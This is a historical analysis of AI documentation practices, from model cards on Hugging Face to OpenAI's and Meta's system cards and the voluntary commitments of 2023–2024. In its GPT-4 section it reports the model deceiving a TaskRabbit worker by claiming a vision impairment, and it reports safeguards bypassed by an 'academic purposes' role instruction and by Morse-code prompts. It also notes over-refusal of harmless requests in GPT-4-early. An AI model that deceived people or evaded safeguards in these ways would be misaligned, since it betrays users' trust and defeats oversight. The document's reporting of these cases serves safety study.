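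*Using Model Card Toolkit for TF Model Transparency* (Shukla, 2020), a walkthrough, appeared four months later, but few people seem to have adopted the toolkit. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and confirmed only one repository that had used the toolkit to make a model card. They found 23 others whose developers had put model cards in their README files without it. Companies may have used the toolkit in private code, which the search could not cover. The toolkit's code last changed in July 2023, and its repository is now archived, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

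Inside Google, the format spread partly through its inventors. Fang and Miao thanked six of the nine people who wrote "Model Cards for Model Reporting" in their acknowledgements. They also reported that the team behind MediaPipe, a collection of computer vision models, had written a card for each of its open-source models. Different people could write the card and build the model. For example, a January 2021 card for a face detection model credits Kartynnik (2021) with providing the card and a colleague with creating the model.

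Google also narrowed the wide readership that Mitchell and colleagues had intended. In an undated account on its *Model Cards* site, the company describes its current cards as "technical artifacts designed for developers and other more technical audiences", but adds that regulators and ordinary users may still find them useful.

### The README becomes the card

Each model on Hugging Face has its own repository, and the site displays the repository's README, a file that developers already wrote, under the label "Model Card". The file starts with a short header of metadata, such as the model's language and licence (English and MIT for GPT-2). Software can read these fields, so visitors can search for models by language or licence. Below the header, the developer writes ordinary text, for which Hugging Face supplied templates, a guidebook and training materials. The usual sections cover training,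 evaluation, uses, limitations, citation and how to start using the model. Hugging Face also encouraged a section on environmental impact, which was not among the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues had suggested.

With this design, having a card took almost no effort. Nobody checked the README's content or structure when a developer uploaded a model, so a single line of text could appear under the same label as a careful evaluation. In decoupling terms, the site provided the visible form and left the substance to each uploader.

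Hugging Face's staff wrote some of the missing documentation themselves. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, they explained that they had added text to complete a card written by OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Migrate model card from transformers-repo* records the transfer of this text from the company's software library to the model's own README. The staff did not reach every popular model quickly. In October 2021, forum user lzy9123 (2021) pointed out in *Missing model card and license of openai-gpt* that another OpenAI model had neither a card nor a licence. Bhat and colleagues found at least four cards that Hugging Face had written on behalf of a model's creators. Such a card can help users by collecting scattered information, but it does not serve the other half of a model card's purpose, which was to make the original developers think about their model before they release it.

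Mitchell also moved from Google to Hugging Face (Chae, Kim and colleagues, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). Her move is an example of the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described. Teachers and toolmakers spread the format further. By 2023, Code.org and Kaggle, two sites that teach programming and data science, had lessons on model cards, and the US Census Bureau and the software company Salesforce offered tools for generating them.

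### What 32,000 cards contained

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of these early cards. It covers all 74,970 public model repositories on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022, from 20,455 accounts. The number of repositories had been doubling every 22 weeks. The study found cards in 32,111 repositories, or 42.8 percent, although its text also gives the figure as 44.2 percent. Models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of all downloads.

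Liang and colleagues searched the cards' headings and text for keywords to identify which sections each card contained. A mention of carbon dioxide, for instance, counted as a section on environmental impact. This method does not measure how well a developer covered a subject. The table shows the share of cards with each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
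|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly documented how they built their models, and few discussed how well the models worked or where they failed. The average card had 191 words, compared with 521 for the cards of the 100 most downloaded models. Even among those 100 cards, fewer than half had an evaluation section.

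Developers who reported evaluations tended to give one figure for a whole test dataset instead of the disaggregated results that model cards were meant to contain. Liang and colleagues did not count how many cards reported results by group. They also removed tables from the text before estimating what the sections discussed, so their estimates miss the test results that developers often put in tables.

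The limitations sections varied in usefulness. Of the cards that had one, 30.1 percent discussed the data, such as bias in the training text, and 27.2 percent discussed the model, such as a maximum input length. Disclaimers, such as a statement that a model was not for clinical diagnosis, appeared in 11.6 percent. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2 percent of limitations sections had a disclaimer. A disclaimer may protect a developer from blame without showing the user how often the model fails. In sections on uses, only 8.1 percent of developers described uses to avoid.

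Newer cards were also less complete in most respects. After adjusting for model type, Liang and colleagues estimated that the share of cards with a limitations section fell by 0.28 percentage points a week and the share with an evaluation section by 0.08 points, while the share with a training section rose by about 0.2 points. They interpreted the fall in limitations sections as increasing reluctance to discuss limitations. Another possible explanation is that the site was growing so fast that newcomers soon outnumbered earlier uploaders. The average card could then get worse even if everyone who had written good cards continued to do so.

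Environmental impact was the only other section that became more common, mostly because software added it automatically. Of the 639 cards with such a section, 542 contained the standard text of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that train a model for the user and write part of its card. Someone had probably written the section independently in the other 97, or 0.3 percent of all cards. Liang and colleagues welcomed the automatic figures because they make developers more aware of a model's emissions. The figures give readers information they would otherwise lack, but they are poor evidence that developers were thinking about emissions, since a developer could publish one without reading it.

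Bhat and colleagues had looked at far fewer documents, but they read each one. They collected 50 model cards from Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub and 28 from companies, along with 30 GitHub READMEs that did not mention model cards, for comparison. They turned the nine-section template into 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer had described when people should not use the model. Six people tested the questions and revised those they disagreed on, and one researcher then rated all 132 documents.

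Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32 percent described uses to avoid, and 35 percent discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10 percent explained how the developer had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10 percent supported the discussion with measurements. Forty-five documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points, so users had to find the information in a text written for researchers.

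On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much of the recommended information as the comparison group of READMEs, whose authors had never mentioned model cards. Bhat and colleagues concluded that promoting the idea and labelling every README a "Model Card" had been ineffective. Companies and GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves did better, particularly on uses to avoid and evaluation results. The study cannot show whether choosing the format helped them or whether they were more careful to begin with.

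Good and bad answers could also receive the same score. One Hugging Face developer described a model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a widely used type of language model). This counted as a description of the text the model was for, although it did not say whether the model suited news, social media or speech. The chipmaker Nvidia, by contrast, warned users that its PeopleNet model might miss objects that were smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, more than 20 percent hidden, or in dim light. Salesforce wrote on one card that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model, without discussing the issue further. Leaving out this data does not prevent bias, because other information, such as a postcode, can stand in for it.

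### An experiment on downloads

Developers would have a reason to write better cards if the cards attracted users. Models with cards received 90.5 percent of downloads, but the cards may not have caused this. A well-funded research group may produce both a popular model and good documentation, and Hugging Face's staff had written cards for some models that were already popular.

Liang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. They selected 42 models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a new card for each, averaging 597 words. They added 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They then compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before the change and the three weeks after. As controls, they randomly chose 92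 similar models and left their documentation unchanged.

The analysis used a method called difference-in-differences. If downloads of the models with new cards rose by 10 percent, the cards might have been responsible, or the whole site might have become busier. If downloads of the comparison models rose by 8 percent over the same weeks, only the remaining 2 points could be due to the cards. Liang and colleagues first divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so that the most popular models would not dominate, and then fitted this equation:

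Y = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × Treated × After

Y is a model's adjusted downloads. "Treated" is 1 for models with new cards and 0 for the others, and "After" is 1 for the weeks after the change and 0 for the weeks before. β₁ is the difference between the groups at the start, and β₂ is the change in the comparison group. β₃, the estimated effect, is the extra change among models with new cards. The estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the new cards.

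The results differed between the two batches. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2 percent for models with new cards and by 2.4 percent for the comparison group, so the estimated effect was slightly below zero. In the second, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5 percent), while the comparison group did not change significantly.

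Liang and colleagues suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. A general fall in activity would also have affected the comparison models, so the method should have subtracted it. The two batches more likely disagreed because they contained so few models. The second had only 16, so a surge of interest in a few of them for unrelated reasons could have raised the average considerably. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that a detailed card can increase downloads, but not enough to say that it usually does.

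Even a reliable increase in downloads would not show that users were making better decisions, because download counts don't record whether anyone read the card, or chose a more suitable model or added a safeguard as a result. A good card might also reduce downloads. For example, a hospital might learn from the limitations section that a model performs badly on its patients and decide not to use it.

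Each card in the experiment took about 40 minutes to write. That is long enough to gather and organize known facts about a model, but hardly long enough to assemble test data for different groups and measure the model's errors on them. Templates reduced the effort of writing a card, which was already fairly low, but did much less to reduce the effort of evaluating a model.

### Prompting developers as they work

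Bhat and colleagues thought documentation was poor partly because developers left it until the end. In a project first released in 2022, they built DocML, a tool for computational notebooks, the documents in which data scientists combine code, results and notes. DocML displayed the sections of a model card beside the notebook. It explained each section when the user pointed to its title, linked to good examples, and warned users who exported a card with empty sections. It also connected each section to the relevant code, so that someone who changed the model could find the text to update.

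Researchers tested DocML with 16 people who had experience with notebooks and had shared at least one model. All 16 learned about model cards beforehand, and half received DocML. Each person had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the documentation, then another 20 to build a new model and update the card. The researchers had planted three errors in the original card, where its text contradicted the notebook.

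Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, for example noting that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs. None of the eight without it did. The result is promising but far from conclusive, because if three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group. The tool did not help people find mistakes. The DocML group corrected 9 of its 24 planted errors, and the other group corrected 10. DocML did make it easier to find the relevant code and to keep the card and the notebook consistent. Bhat and colleagues acknowledged that a one-hour laboratory session could not show how such prompts would work over months of ordinary development.

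Few other studies had measured the effects of documentation. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed formats and 21 empirical studies. They identified four ways documentation might help: informing users, helping teams discuss risks, making developers consider ethics, and improving development generally. They found limited evidence directly linking documentation to better outcomes. Many formats had been tried only by writing an example document, which shows that someone can fill in the form but not that it changes behaviour.

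One of the studies in the review came closer to testing how documentation affects decisions. In 2021, Boyd gave 23 practitioners a dataset and a scenario, and gave some of them documentation for the data. Those with documentation were more likely to notice ethical problems unprompted, though the others often recognised the problems when Boyd pressed them. Both groups had difficulty working out what to do, so documentation may help people notice problems without helping them solve them.

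Winecoff and Bogen also found reasons for the empty sections in public cards. Developers often believe that documentation counts less than product work toward promotion, and it frequently benefits people on other teams or at other companies. Under time pressure, some copy text from documents about other systems or leave questions blank. Some misunderstand how bias arises and state that it isn't relevant to their work. Others recognise a risk but feel unqualified to predict every use, worry that a list of known problems will give readers false confidence, or want to avoid personal responsibility. A better template can help developers who forgot to consider a question, but it helps much less when they have a reason not to answer. Organisations generally prioritised documentation only when a regulation required it or a client asked for it.

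### Cards for open-weight models in 2026

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, meaning those whose weights anyone can download, as of 11 January 2026. They found cards for 498 and safety-related information in 376. These figures are not comparable with the 42.8 percent from 2022, which covered every model on the site, including thousands that hardly anyone used.

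Later documentation covered a wider range of subjects than the first cards did. Chae and colleagues counted keywords and found terms related to information security in the documentation of 288 models, terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in 256, and terms related to harmful bias in 183. As in the earlier study, a keyword shows only that a subject was mentioned. Many developers wrote that a model "may generate harmful content", but users could not check or act on this warning because the developers did not explain how they had tested the model, what failures they had seen or which kinds of attack made its safeguards fail.

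The use of safety terms depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Meta's and Google's cards used them frequently and the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models used few, while the number of downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation. Bhat and colleagues had likewise found no significant difference between the cards of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and those of the next 270. Liang and colleagues showed that the most popular models have longer cards than the site's average, but among models that are already widely used, extra popularity does not seem to bring better documentation.

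Developers now often train one model on the outputs of another, or use another model to judge its answers. Chae and colleagues also noted that the new model may inherit the other model's biases or refusal patterns, and that developers rarely disclose these links in any standard way. This problem hardly arose for a smile detector trained on photographs. Chae and colleagues proposed a safety card that would list the models that influenced a new one, describe how the developer trained it to behave safely, and report how its safeguards performed in tests.

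Chae and colleagues doubted that a better card would be enough, because a card is not legally binding. Of 500 models, only 106 came with an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. More than 60 percent had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which give users broad rights to use, modify and redistribute the models. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence does not legally allow restrictions on use. If they are right, users of a model released under Apache 2.0 are free to ignore the out-of-scope uses listed on its card.

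## From model cards to system cards, 2022–2023

In 2022, Meta and OpenAI started to publish documents about whole AI systems rather than single models. Both came to call them system cards. Meta's explained to users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show them, while OpenAI's reported the risks that its staff and outside experts had found in a product before its release, and the precautions the company had taken.

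### General-purpose models and the 2019 template

The smile detector on Mitchell and colleagues' example card did one task, and every test photograph was labelled with the correct answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), by contrast, gives a general-purpose language model's results on a bar exam, three sommelier exams, school mathematics and programming problems, and customers went on to use the model for much else. A developer cannot measure errors by group on a task it has not anticipated, so a list of intended uses with matching test results could cover only a fraction of what people would do with such a model.

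Most requests to a chatbot, unlike exam questions, have no agreed answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives the example of the sentence "I will kill you", which is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story. To score such outputs, a developer has to write a policy on what the model should do, then count how often the model departs from it. Readers therefore cannot properly compare figures from developers with different policies.

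A model's outputs also depend on the instructions and software around it. OpenAI found that one of the most effective ways to break GPT-4's safeguards was to write a standing instruction telling it to adopt an extreme viewpoint "for academic purposes". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, researchers noticed that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to people's requests, apparently to make its pictures more diverse. Testing the model alone would probably have shown a different mix of faces from the one users saw.

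The mismatch was greater for products that combined several models. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot in which some models wrote replies and others checked them for safety. One of its classifiers, which judged whether a user was acting in bad faith, depended on user feedback, crowdworkers' ratings and another set of safety classifiers. The paper argued that model cards would be "practically useless" for explaining such a system. *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (2022), by researchers at Meta, treated model cards as workable for GPT-type models but recommended documents similar to IBM's FactSheets for systems made of several models.

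### Meta's explanations of ranking

Meta introduced its system cards in February 2022. *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a prototype for Instagram's feed ranking, which orders unseen posts from the accounts a person follows by how likely that person is to be interested in them. Instagram's Equity team already had model cards for its models, so the pilot could start with models that were well documented.

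Meta wanted to go beyond model cards because one model can have different effects in different products. An image classifier may help one system flag harmful posts and another recommend posts. A model card can report how often the classifier is wrong, but the consequences of a mistake depend on the rest of the system.

Procope, Cheema and colleagues, in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, described the design of a system card using a fictional ranking system. The first page gives the system's purpose, authors and version, with a diagram of how its components connect. From there the reader can open a model card for each model, a summary of how the whole system performs, and information on parts that do not use machine learning, such as human review. A walkthrough then takes an example input through each step, and the reader may be able to change the input and see how the response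 changes.

Meta also listed several difficulties. Its systems changed constantly, and because it was always running experiments on different users, one card might not be equally relevant to everybody. Simplifying a technical explanation could make it wrong, sometimes through a single word. Too much detail could help people manipulate the system. Procope and colleagues' answer to the last problem was to give different readers different levels of information.

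Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) announced 22 system cards that June, covering features such as Feed, Stories and Reels. The cards, available in 22 languages, told users how each system ranked content, some of the predictions it made about them, and which controls they could use. Meta had a commercial reason to explain itself, because Instagram had caused an uproar the previous July by filling people's feeds with posts from accounts they did not follow (Fortune, 2023).

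A user could act on this information, for example by changing a setting, but could not learn from it whether the ranking worked worse for some groups than for others. Model cards were designed to report such differences. Meta later added cards for systems that generate text and images, and its *System cards* page still gives their purpose as helping people understand how its AI systems work.

### OpenAI's document for DALL·E 2

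In February 2021, OpenAI was still following the 2019 template. Its model card for the first DALL·E cited Mitchell and colleagues and used headings such as "Model Details" and "Intended Use". The card covered only the component that compressed images to reduce the memory needed to train the main model.

In April 2022, OpenAI published a different kind of document for DALL·E 2, titled *DALL·E 2 Preview – Risks and Limitations*. It summarised the company's initial findings on potential risks and the measures it was taking against them during a limited preview. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI had invited 23 outside researchers in February to look for flaws, and one of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI did so, giving about 400 people access for non-commercial purposes only.

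The document included examples of biased pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. OpenAI's researchers had also tried to filter sexual images out of the training data, partly to avoid harm to women, and found that the model then produced fewer pictures of women overall. The 2019 template had a place for such trade-offs under ethical considerations, but this entire document was about risks and mitigations. OpenAI also warned that even a harmless preview might prompt others to invest more in similar technology.

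OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported on 18 May that users had created over 3 million images, that the company had improved its text filters, and that it would admit up to 1,000 more people a week. The April account of who had access and how the filters worked was therefore partly out of date within about six weeks.

OpenAI almost certainly took the name "system card" from Meta. In a footnote to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI wrote that the document "takes inspiration from the concepts of model cards and system cards", and cited Mitchell and colleagues' paper, Meta's February 2022 announcement and its own DALL·E 2 document. The timing also fits, since the DALL·E 2 document came out a few weeks after Meta's announcement. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, links to the DALL·E 2 document under the file name "system-card.md". OpenAI could have renamed the file after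 April 2022, so the link does not prove that it used the term then, but there is no sign that it invented the term independently. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) also credits Meta with formalising the concept.

OpenAI borrowed little from Meta beyond the name and the wider scope. It counted use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system. It did not adopt Meta's diagram, linked model cards or walkthrough. Much of what it wrote was for specialists in AI safety rather than for people curious about a product.

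### Testing GPT-4 before release

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page technical report (Willison, 2023). The system card, which was the later part of the report, was about 30 pages long before its references, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had wanted a model card to be one or two pages.

OpenAI examined 12 areas of risk. Some, such as invented facts ("hallucinations"), bias and loss of privacy, would have suited a model card. Others were ways people might misuse the model, including planning violence, spreading disinformation, acquiring weapons and breaking into computers. OpenAI also considered whether the model might seek power, how it interacted with other software, whether users would trust it too much, and how its release might affect jobs and the pace of competition between AI developers.

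In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting more than 50 outside experts for red-teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave as an attacker would. Those who studied chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines. This was an early dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm. GPT-4 made the research faster, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But many of its answers were too vague or impractical to use, its longer answers contained more errors, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own to produce these weapons. The testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose.

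Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching scientific papers, modifying compounds and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found alternative chemicals that were for sale, and the tester ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound still arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI did not know whether this was a mistake or whether the supplier had recognised the buyer as a researcher, a question that could not have come up if the model had been tested without the tools.

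The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC placed the model in a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

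ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the overall task. But it did not have the final model, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and it could not train the model further for the task. OpenAI stated that ARC would need to test the final model and train it further before anyone could reliably judge the released version.

Red-teaming can prove that a failure is possible, but it does not show how common the failure is or rule out others. The results also depend on who does the testing. OpenAI acknowledged that its expert testers tended to have university or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its recruitment probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. It thanked the testers by name and said that taking part did not mean they endorsed its plans.

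### Results before and after mitigation

OpenAI compared GPT-4-early, which followed instructions but had few safeguards, with GPT-4-launch, the version for the public. It changed the model's behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. OpenAI also had GPT-4 grade answers against a written rubric, which separated refusals in the desired style from evasive refusals, disallowed content and safe answers. The model earned a reward for refusing harmful requests. It also earned one for answering requests known to be safe, because GPT-4-early had also refused harmless ones.

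The GPT-4 system card shows answers from GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch side by side. When asked where to find unlicensed guns, the early version named websites and the launch version declined. OpenAI stated that it had cherry-picked these examples, so they do not show how large the change was overall.

Most of the percentages compare GPT-4 with an older model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a public set of test prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the new safeguards, because the two models also differed in other ways. An exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. OpenAI credited its mitigations with raising accuracy on these questions from 30 percent in an earlier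 version of GPT-4 to about 60 percent.

The 82 percent figure is also a relative reduction. It would be correct for a model that went from answering 50 of every 100 disallowed requests to answering 9, or from 10 to about 2. A customer would want to know the underlying rates, but the card shows them only as bars on a chart.

OpenAI published some findings that were awkward for it. It had asked expert forecasters how launching GPT-4 might speed up a race between AI developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce the risk. OpenAI released GPT-4 without that delay. It also described its safeguards as brittle in some cases and said it had designed and tested them mostly in English.

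OpenAI also revised the GPT-4 system card after the model's release. In one passage, it thanks Shane Jones, a software engineer, for reporting that GPT-4 refused some image requests in plain English but would sometimes send them to DALL·E 3 when they were written in Morse code. DALL·E 3's card dates from October 2023, so OpenAI must have added the passage long after March.

### What OpenAI withheld and what it kept

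Citing competition and safety, OpenAI openly declined to give details of GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. One chart plots the performance of several models against training compute, but on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1, so readers can see the trend but not the amount. OpenAI planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

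OpenAI disclosed that its training data came from public and licensed sources, that most of it was in English, and that it had removed some erotic text. It did not break the data down by group, which Mitchell and colleagues had treated as the minimum. In its *OpenAI* scorecard for GPT-4, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores developers on openness, gave the company no credit for disclosing the data's copyright status.

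The table compares the GPT-4 card with the nine sections of the 2019 template. "Dropped" means most of the information specified for that section is missing.

| Section or content | Status | In the GPT-4 card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Changed | Names the developer and general type of model, but not its size or architecture |
| Intended use | Changed | Mainly prohibited uses, such as high-risk government decisions |
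| Factors | Dropped | No list of relevant and tested groups, only a mention of weaker performance in some languages |
| Metrics | Changed | Rates of disallowed, toxic or false output instead of the four error rates |
| Evaluation data | Changed | Mostly private prompts and experts' probing, with some public test sets |
| Training data | Dropped | General sources and one filter, without the composition |
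| Quantitative analyses | Changed | Comparisons between models instead of between groups |
| Ethical considerations | Kept | Expanded into 12 areas of risk |
| Caveats and recommendations | Kept | Remaining weaknesses and advice to other developers |
| Expert red-teaming | Added | More than 50 outside experts |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Added | Weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication |
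| Results before and after mitigation | Added | Selected answers from the early and launch versions |
| Safeguards around the model | Added | Usage policies, monitoring and content classifiers |
| Effects on society | Added | Jobs and competition between AI developers |

### The Claude 2 and Llama 2 documents

OpenAI kept this form for its next releases. The *GPTV System Card*, on GPT-4's ability to interpret images, and the DALL·E 3 card both repeat the footnote about model cards and system cards. In the DALL·E 3 abstract, OpenAI said the card covers its work to prepare the product for deployment, including expert red-teaming, evaluations of key risks, and mitigations.

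Anthropic and Meta kept more of the older template when they released language models in July 2023. The Claude 2 section of Anthropic's *Model Card and Evaluations for Claude Models* had headings for intended uses, prohibited uses, training data and ethical considerations, much as Mitchell and colleagues had suggested. Anthropic also reported tests of harmful answers, truthfulness and general ability, as OpenAI had. It used another benchmark to check whether the model relied on stereotypes about age, race, religion and other characteristics. Like OpenAI, it did not disclose the model's size, and it described its training data only in general terms.

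Meta put a short model card in the appendix of its Llama 2 paper and covered safety in the main text. Meta disclosed the number of weights, the amount of training text, the hours of computing time and the estimated carbon emissions, but did not list its data sources. More than 350 people took part in red-teaming. Meta also counted how often pronouns and terms for different groups appeared in the training text, and compared the tone of the model's writing about those groups. Because developers could download the weights and choose their own safeguards, Meta told them to test the safety of their own applications.

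By the end of 2023, a document's name was a poor guide to its contents. Anthropic's "model card" had more in common with OpenAI's "system card" than OpenAI's had with the system cards Meta wrote for Instagram users. Neither the Claude 2 nor the Llama 2 document fully provided the disaggregated evaluation proposed in 2019. Their group tests mostly measured how a model writes or reasons about groups of people, not how well it works for users in those groups.

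### Adaptation or replacement

These changes may be a case of re-invention, in which developers adapted a useful practice to models with new risks. Developers may also have begun writing a different document, closer to a pre-release risk assessment, under a name that people already trusted.

One argument for seeing system cards as an adaptation of model cards is that general-purpose models needed a different document. A single error rate is not very informative for a model with no fixed task, and the model's ability to help with weapons or fraud matters even to people who never use it. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, point out that the model card template's section on ethical considerations already covered risks, harms and mitigations, and they propose keeping those topics under the heading "risk environment and risk management". Mitchell and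 colleagues had also called for adversarial testing alongside model cards. On this view, OpenAI expanded one of the template's nine sections and included adversarial testing in the document.

Others have treated the documents as related. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, describes datasheets, model cards and system cards as one "family". Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare a model to an engine and a system to the whole car, and suggest that a system card should include or link to a model card. Meta's design fits this description well, but OpenAI did not publish a separate GPT-4 model card that its system card could include.

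The evidence for replacement is mainly what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 card, above all error rates for different groups of people. The card's section on bias relies on examples, such as versions of the model that hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. OpenAI wrote that using GPT-4 in decisions about opportunities or resources would require careful evaluation across groups, but it left that work to others. The technical report does break down one benchmark by language, and GPT-4 beat the best earlier English-language result in 24 of the 26 other languages tested. This breakdown is useful, but it is based on multiple-choice questions that OpenAI had machine-translated.

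The omissions were also harder to see than under the old headings. Unlike the smile detector's card, the GPT-4 card has no list of untested factors, so readers have to notice for themselves which groups are missing.

OpenAI's document also drew on other sources. The company cited a 2022 hazard analysis of code-writing models when choosing which risks to examine, and it took the idea of red-teaming from security work. It titled its first document of this kind "Risks and Limitations" and GPT-4's "system card", so it may well have settled on the content before the name.

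The name "model card" had a good reputation. Meta described model cards as a broadly accepted standard, and Vox called the DALL·E 2 document a model card and praised such cards as one of the good new norms that AI developers had adopted voluntarily. OpenAI thus received credit for a practice whose central measurement it would soon leave out. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the name for its reputation, and it stated in a footnote that the document often dealt with the system and not just the model.

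The GPT-4 card also fell short of a full risk assessment, which usually estimates how likely and how severe each harm is and compares the result with a limit set in advance. OpenAI described the release as a balance between minimising risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment, but did not state what level of risk would have stopped it.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had to document general-purpose models, but both added risk testing and kept tests related to social groups. Meta also disclosed its model's size and computing time. New technology therefore explains why developers added material much better than it explains why OpenAI removed some. The Claude 2 and Llama 2 documents can fairly be described as adaptations of the model card, while the GPT-4 card is closer to a replacement.

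System cards were also harder to check. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat its comparison of the early and launch versions of GPT-4, because the public had no access to GPT-4-early or to most of the prompts. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research when it released DALL·E 2, later argued for independent audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that public information rarely reveals whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings, and that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework".

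## Pledges and safety frameworks make the reports routine, 2023–2024

Between July 2023 and May 2024, governments obtained two sets of public promises from leading AI developers and issued a code of conduct for them. Under all three, developers were to publish reports on new models, which no law yet required. During the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks, policies that name capability thresholds and the precautions required when a model reaches them. Developers could then use a card to show whether a new model had crossed a threshold.

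### Three voluntary agreements

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 30 October, G7 leaders agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct. Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024.

| | White House | Hiroshima | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier | The "most advanced" AI systems | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones |
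| What to publish | A report on each significant new public release | A transparency report on each significant new release | A safety framework, and reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses |
| Deadline | None | None | The next AI summit, for the framework only |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

The White House commitments came closest to a specification for a system card. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to report their safety evaluations, limitations that affected how people should use the model, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. This list combined parts of the 2019 template with the kind of testing OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 four months earlier. The companies did not promise to describe their training data or to break down errors by group. They could also withhold results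 on dangerous capabilities if they thought publishing them would be irresponsible.

In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien considered the pledge's explicit focus on frontier models notable. This focus exempted every model already on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies also left unclear whether the "current" frontier meant the frontier in July 2023 or at the time of each later release. On the second reading, a developer whose new model only equalled a rival's would not have to publish a report. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists six system cards that the company had released since signing. One is for Operator, a web-browsing agent that the pledge may not have covered. The list has no card for GPT-4 Turbo, which was released between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

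The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) reported that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists similar contents for reports and adds risks to human rights. It also advises developers to keep the reports up to date and make them clear enough for users to interpret a model's output, aims similar to those of Mitchell and colleagues. But the G7 governments described the code as voluntary guidance and promised only to develop ways of monitoring it.

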